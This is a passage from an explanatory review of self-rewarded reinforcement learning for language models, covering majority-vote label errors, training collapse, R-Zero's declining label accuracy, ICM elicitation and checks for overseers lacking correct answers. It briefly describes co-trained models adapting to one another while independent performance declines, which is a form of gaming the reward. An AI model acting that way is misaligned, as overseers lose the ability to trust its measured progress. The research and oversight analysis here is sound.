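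Random errors can still do harm. The same review reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flips, although the theory predicts only slower learning. When Zhu and Kang used random integers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, the model became worse than it was before training. Labels chosen independently for each problem can still produce coherent errors if one habit is rewarded on many of the problems. Guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 might be such a habit here.

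### Following the updates through training

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice for 26 steps, once with each reward, using the same 256 problems at each step. The table compares the two possible updates at three points in the majority-vote run.

| Step | Cosine on the same batch | Shrinkage | Misdirection | Cosine between two reference-answer updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.927 | −0.055 | 0.428 | 0.647 |
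| 10 | 0.810 | 0.143 | 0.621 | 0.265 |
| 20 | 0.972 | 0.020 | 0.239 | 0.658 |

The paper says the equivalence holds at every checkpoint examined, but step 10 only partly supports this. The errors there were still incoherent, but the updates were too noisy to calculate a corrected cosine. A second run with a different random seed showed the same dip, which the researchers could not explain.

Majority-vote training also corrected wrong majorities on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 started with a wrong majority among 64 answers. By step 20, 13 of those 66 (20%) had a right majority. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, the researchers split one model's answers into two halves and found that 7% of wrong majorities in one half were right in the other. Only 3 of the 68 right majorities became wrong. This is better evidence of transfer between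 problems than the two problems in He and colleagues' test, though formatting may again have contributed.

Training on reference answers still improved accuracy more than majority voting did. At step 20, majority accuracy on all of MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with reference answers. Doubling the batch size in the majority-vote run did not close the gap at step 10. If the gap came from random errors in each update, a larger batch should have narrowed it.

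One possible cause is that errors accumulate across steps. They add up faster when they share a direction, because errors in unrelated directions partly cancel. From step 3 to step 11, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.400 for the reference-answer updates and 0.001 for a random reward. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had pointed in unrelated directions.

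This small overlap fits the earlier measurements. With about 80 wrong votes per batch, a cosine of 0.030 between whole batches corresponds to an alignment of about 0.0004 between individual errors. That is too small to distinguish from noise within one batch, but it can be detected across several steps.

It also seems too small to cause collapse by itself. Before training, a batch's total error was 0.43 times as long as its reference-answer update. If this ratio and the two cosines stayed constant, the accumulated error would approach $0.43\sqrt{0.030/0.400}$, or about 12%, of the accumulated reference-answer signal. For errors to dominate, they would have to become larger or more coherent, or the reference-answer signal would have to weaken.

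Old labels made the updates worse. At step 20, the researchers relabeled the model's responses with the original model's majority answers. These were right on 33% of problems, close to the current model's 35%, but they gave only 63% of the reference-answer update, compared with 98% for current labels. Shafayat and colleagues nevertheless found training more stable with fixed labels. The two results are compatible, because labels that push the model less strongly toward right answers at each step may still stop it from drifting toward the same answer for every problem.

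### Whether collapse begins when errors become coherent

The runs in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* are too short to settle this. In 26 steps, the model saw about 6,700 of 29,000 training problems, probably none twice. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 400 to 600 steps. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts that wrong labels will do more harm when many problems share a misconception or when training repeats the same problems until errors build up. It also reports that entropy rose sharply in the majority-vote run after step 15 but does not analyze that period.

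Wrong labels evidently stop canceling out later in training. Wang and colleagues prevented collapse by giving zero weight to problems with wrong pseudo-labels, which should have made little difference if those errors had still been canceling out. The simplest explanation consistent with both findings is that errors start out specific to each problem and align as the same wrong answer becomes the label for more problems. This would fit Ding's theory, in which collapse follows a direction that all problems share.

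A few repeated answers could have a large effect. Suppose the answer 0 wins on 2% of the mislabeled problems, these errors are perfectly parallel, and all the others are unrelated. The average alignment between errors is then $0.02^2$, or 0.0004, which is hard to detect. If 0 wins on 15%, the alignment is 0.0225, about the same as for the reference-answer gradients. Real errors would be less parallel, so 0 would have to win on a larger share of the problems to produce the same alignment.

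The closest measurement in language models is of answers rather than gradients. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the different final answers in each batch during self-rewarded training. The number fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer across whole batches. This shows that the model began giving the same wrong answer to different problems around the time of the collapse, but not whether the gradients from those errors became coherent first.

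The paper attributes this to a shared push, like the one in Ding's theory, that makes an answer more likely to win on other problems each time it wins a vote. Changing the few tokens of the final answer also incurs a much smaller KL penalty than changing the whole solution. That could be why some collapsed models still reasoned correctly before giving a constant answer.

To block this route, Ye and colleagues excluded the answer tokens from the update, so the reward could change only the reasoning and formatting. Training stayed stable on three models over roughly 350 steps. This result supports their explanation, but they also made two other changes that may have contributed to the stability. They replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to the share of the group that gave the same answer, and they added a reward for correct formatting.

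Training may sometimes fail without coherent errors, because incoherent errors can also dominate if the responses provide almost no signal toward right answers. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started training on AIME 2025 with almost no right answers and ended with none.

No published study appears to have measured error coherence in a language model from the start of self-rewarded training through collapse. The corrected cosine would not work for this, because it is undefined once no problem has both right and wrong responses. The alignment between errors could still be measured until the votes become unanimous. A study would need to save gradients regularly, starting well before accuracy peaks, and track both this alignment and the strength of the reference-answer signal. If alignment rose only after most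 answers were identical, it would be a result of the collapse. If it rose before then, and did so in runs with 512 problems but not in runs with 32, coherent errors would be a much more likely cause.

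## What the findings imply for supervising models beyond human competence

Researchers could see accuracy fall during collapse because they had the correct answers, which they kept out of training. Self-rewarded training is most useful on problems where nobody has the answers, and there a collapse would be much harder to notice. Shafayat and colleagues argue that models will have to train on such problems to exceed human performance.

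Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but it requires correct answers to check the model against. Majority votes may become less reliable as questions get harder, and a mistake that the model repeats in every sample looks like knowledge. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Early stopping

Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with their correct answers, and used accuracy on them to decide when to stop training. At that step the model was also close to its best on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, because accuracy on all the tests peaked at nearly the same time. The peak was about 75% of the final performance of the model trained on reference answers.

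Labeling 174 problems takes little work. If a model answers each one once and gets about half right, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 3.8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a slow decline.

To supervise a model beyond human competence, an overseer would have to track its accuracy on questions people can answer and use that to decide when to stop training on questions they can't. This works only if accuracy on both kinds of question peaks at about the same time. Shafayat and colleagues could not test this because they used only competition problems that people have solved.

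When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with an entropy reward, accuracy peaked later on an easier test, MATH500, than on a harder one, AIME 2025. An overseer with only the MATH500 answers would have stopped training at step 60, about 40 steps after the AIME 2025 peak. The size of this gap may not be typical, because AIME 2025 has just 30 problems and the tests had different length limits. To measure it, researchers could choose a stopping point using easy problems alone, then use hidden answers to hard problems to see how much accuracy was lost by stopping there.

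Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, uses a limited supply of correct answers during training. Two small classifiers use the model's internal activations, the spread of its answers and the length of its responses to predict which pseudo-labels are wrong and how much each would distort the advantages. CARE keeps the pseudo-labels that seem reliable, uses correct answers where the predicted distortion is largest, and discards the remaining problems. With correct answers for 20% of the problems, it consistently beat majority voting and substantially narrowed the gap to training on reference answers.

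CARE spends its budget on problems where the vote is probably wrong but some responses are right. People can answer these problems if the only obstacle is cost, but if they lack the competence, these may be the problems where their answers are least reliable.

### Warning signs that need no answers

A sudden jump in KL divergence is a good reason to stop and investigate, but it gave little advance warning in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run. Nobody knows what level is dangerous, since He and colleagues measured only about twice as much divergence in a collapsed run as in a stable one.

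The flip rate could give an earlier warning, but it also falls when votes settle on correct answers. Counting the different final answers across a problem set would reveal a model that answers 0 to everything, but not one that fails while keeping its answers balanced, as Ding's network did.

These signals are useful mainly as alarms. An alarm can justify stopping, but its absence does not show that the model is still improving.

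An overseer could learn more by comparing the model's current majority answers with those of the original model on the same questions. Label accuracy can change only where the majority answer has changed, so

$$|L_{\text{now}} - L_{\text{start}}| \le \text{share of questions with a changed majority answer}$$

where $L$ is label accuracy. If the majority answer has changed on 5% of the questions, label accuracy can't have fallen by more than five points, even if nobody knows a single correct answer. It can't have risen by more than five points either, so a strict limit on changes would also limit what the vote can gain. When a model collapses to one answer, nearly all its majority answers change, and the bound no longer rules out a large fall.

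This check requires the original model's votes. Saving them also preserves the information about confidence that training tends to remove.

### Label accuracy when a model writes its own problems

Before training, answers with a small majority are wrong more often, which suggests that votes are less reliable on harder questions. Systems that write their own problems are examples of training that keeps seeking out such questions.

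In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) start with two copies of one base model. The challenger writes mathematics problems and the solver answers each one ten times. If a share $p$ of the answers match the most common one, the challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A problem gets a reward of 1 if half the solver's answers agree and 0.2 if nine in ten do. The solver then trains with the majority-vote reward on problems where between three and seven answers agree, and the cycle repeats. The system therefore favors problems on which the solver's answers are split.

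The researchers sampled 200 problems from each of the first three rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The table gives the results in percent.

| Problems from | Original model's accuracy | First-round solver's accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| Round 2 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 69.0 |
| Round 3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 63.0 |

Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that the vote became less reliable as the problems got harder. The first-round solver got fewer right on each new set, but the original model did better on the second set than on the first, so the problems did not get steadily harder for both. GPT-4o may also have made more mistakes on the later problems. Someone watching only the mathematics benchmarks would have missed the worsening labels, since the solver's average rose from 42.6% to 49.1% over the first three rounds and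 fell only in the fourth, to 46.5%.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds with the same base model. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests peaked at 49.1% in round three and fell to 34.6% by round ten, below the original model's 46.2%. In round ten, the majority answer was right on only 2.06% of the valid problems.

Many problems were invalid because they lacked a necessary condition or contradicted themselves. Li and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge samples of 200 problems, and the valid share fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Huang, Yu and colleagues had expected the agreement filter to remove ambiguous problems, but in round five only 27.6% of the problems that passed it were valid. A likely reason is that flawed problems split the vote, and the filter keeps problems with split votes.

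To test whether flawed problems do harm, Li and colleagues trained on 1,273 problems, 507 of them invalid, and then on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those 507. Final accuracy was 46.5% with the original set and 49.9% with the repaired one.

R-Zero is only partial evidence that difficulty makes consensus less reliable. The problems seem to have become harder, but more of them also had no correct answer, and the solver got worse. Difficulty alone can hardly explain a label accuracy of 2% on valid problems.

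Shafayat and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, since their models collapsed when trained on the full DAPO set but not on its easiest third. Easier problems may only delay collapse, though. An early version of their paper reports a collapse on MATH-12K when training lasted more than two epochs.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject flawed problems, using examples labeled by GPT-5.6-Sol. The challenger is then penalized if most of the solver's responses reject its problem, and it gets no reward if the problem repeats a type already in the batch. Without feedback on validity, training collapsed late in the run. The full system reached its highest average benchmark accuracy, 51.9%, after ten rounds, even though only 54.7% of its labels on valid problems were correct, perhaps because errors on different problems partly canceled out.

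R-Quest stops consulting the stronger model once the rounds begin, but it mixes some of the original labeled examples into every round. A laboratory training the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to supply those examples. People might be able to supply them, because noticing a missing condition can take less skill than solving the problem.

Label accuracy does not always fall. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports a steady rise over three rounds with a method that selects which pseudo-labels to train on and gradually adds harder problems. *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-generated training to models that process images, reports benchmark scores that were still rising after five rounds. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the challenger a few human-written examples and adds human-written problems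 to the training pool. R-Zero's scores also rose for three rounds, so short runs cannot show that a system would go ten rounds without declining.

### Errors that several models share

If a model's error is systematic, more samples from it will only confirm the error. A vote among different models could help, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Suppose five models answer true-or-false questions and each is wrong on 30% of them. If their errors are independent, all five agree on about 17% of the questions, and a unanimous verdict is wrong 1.4% of the time. Now suppose that a fifth of the questions involve a common misconception, and that each model gets 90% of these wrong and 15% of the remaining questions wrong. Each model is still wrong on 30% overall, but a unanimous verdict is now wrong 25% of the time. All five also agree on 47% of the questions, which makes them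 look more dependable than before.

It isn't clear which case real models resemble. *One Axis, No Brake* found that groups of different models scored below their best member on questions about common misconceptions, but those models could see one another's answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) says the risk of correlated errors grows as rewards depend less on independent evidence.

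In R-Zero, a related example, the challenger and solver have the same origin. On a fixed set of test problems, the solver rejected only 10% to 26% of the flawed ones, depending on the round. R-Quest's solver, which had learned from outside labels, rejected 86% by round ten. R-Zero's low rate may reflect a blind spot shared by the challenger and solver, but its solver had also never been trained to reject problems. A better test would be to have models from different developers answer the same questions separately and count how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

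### Eliciting what a model already knows

The optimistic view is that models already know many things people cannot check, and that consistency can bring this knowledge out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method for doing so called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It labels a set of claims as true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is better than response B". It searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

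$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the pretrained model can predict the label $y_i$ of each claim $x_i$ from all the other labeled claims. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and resolves any contradictions this creates. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

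Predictability alone would allow the trivial solution of giving every claim the same label, since each label would then be easy to predict. The contradiction count discourages this, because labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true is a contradiction. When the researchers removed the count from a task about comparing chatbot responses, the search almost always gave every claim the same label. On TruthfulQA, it rarely did so even without the count. Majority voting on mathematics problems has no equivalent safeguard, because two unrelated problems can have the same answer without contradiction.

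The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of Llama 3 models fine-tuned on ICM's labels and on other labels.

| Task | Source of the other labels | With the other labels | With ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | Correct answers | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | Correct answers | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Predicting the gender of a blog's author | Correct answers | 80.5 | 79.7 |
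| Comparing chatbot responses | Human annotators | 65.5 | 68.0 |

The gender task comes closest to supervision beyond human competence, because human annotators got only 60% right. But the researchers could confirm the model's advantage only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

Wen and colleagues also tried to make ICM fail. Starting from entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, since the search can correct early mistakes. ICM did no better than chance when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because that rule is unrelated to how the model judges poems. They conclude that ICM can elicit only concepts already salient to the model.

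A concept close to the intended one could be more dangerous than an arbitrary rule. Labels based on what most people believe, for instance, might be as predictable and consistent as labels based on the truth. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues that many prominent features other than knowledge can satisfy consistency requirements. ICM's score on TruthfulQA is some reassurance, but that test covers misconceptions people have already identified.

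ICM's labels also worked better than labels with the same number of random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels more closely match the model's own understanding of the task. That helps if the understanding is sound, but a mistaken understanding could produce equally coherent labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data, but this is hard to verify on questions without known answers.

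None of this contradicts the evidence of collapse, because ICM takes its labels from a pretrained model that stays fixed during the search. The model therefore cannot raise the score by changing its own predictions. This is similar to the stable runs in which Shafayat and colleagues fixed the majority-vote labels in advance.

Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, also tried a version of ICM on a commercial model. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from a reward model built on Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with another model's judgment rather than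 correctness.

No leading laboratory is known to have trained a model at scale on consensus or confidence alone. This assistant is the closest known case, but its reward came from a separate model trained on coherent labels rather than from its own votes or certainty, and the researchers supplied the standard of being helpful, harmless and honest. The majority-vote and certainty runs described in earlier sections used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

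### Checks outside the model's beliefs

He et al. argue that rewards based on a model's own beliefs cannot reliably take it beyond what it already knows. They recommend external rewards, which can come from comparing the model's predictions with the actual next words in unlabeled text, or from tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check.

The researchers' example of an easily checked task is Countdown, but they used the model itself as the verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After the model proposed an arithmetic expression, they prompted it to judge whether the expression used each given number exactly once and equaled the target. Its true-or-false answer determined the reward. A separate program checked whether each expression was correct, but the researchers used it only to measure accuracy and to reward a comparison run.

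The experiment is therefore still self-rewarded training, although He and colleagues present it as external reward. Only the list of rules came from outside. Both models became more accurate than they did with average sequence probability as the reward. The rules gave the model explicit conditions to check, whereas a certainty reward measures only how sure the model is. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned only when the prompt told it not to look for a new expression.

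After an early drop, reward accuracy recovered and settled above 0.5, but this does not by itself show that the model could recognize wrong solutions. A model that solves 80% of the puzzles and approves every answer has a reward accuracy of 0.8. The rise in true accuracy is better evidence, because approving everything would give all responses the same reward and leave the model nothing to learn from.

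A program that checks solutions does not depend on the model's judgment. He et al. give as examples compilers and Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. These tools do not become less reliable as the model improves.

Such checking has worked on a proof too long for a person to check by hand. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Their verdict does not depend on how confident Claude was or how many of its attempts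 agreed.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture they care about. In programming, tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. Many other questions have no mechanical check, such as whether a policy will work, whether an essay is insightful or whether a long series of actions served the user's interests. Experiments can settle some scientific questions, but often too slowly to reward thousands of responses per training step.

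*J-Zero* (2026) extends self-written tasks to such areas by training a judge alongside the challenger and the solver, using a set of predefined preference pairs. The judge can score any kind of response, but it is a learned model that changes during training. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that models trained together can adapt to one another while their performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. An overseer would still need some questions with trusted answers to detect this.
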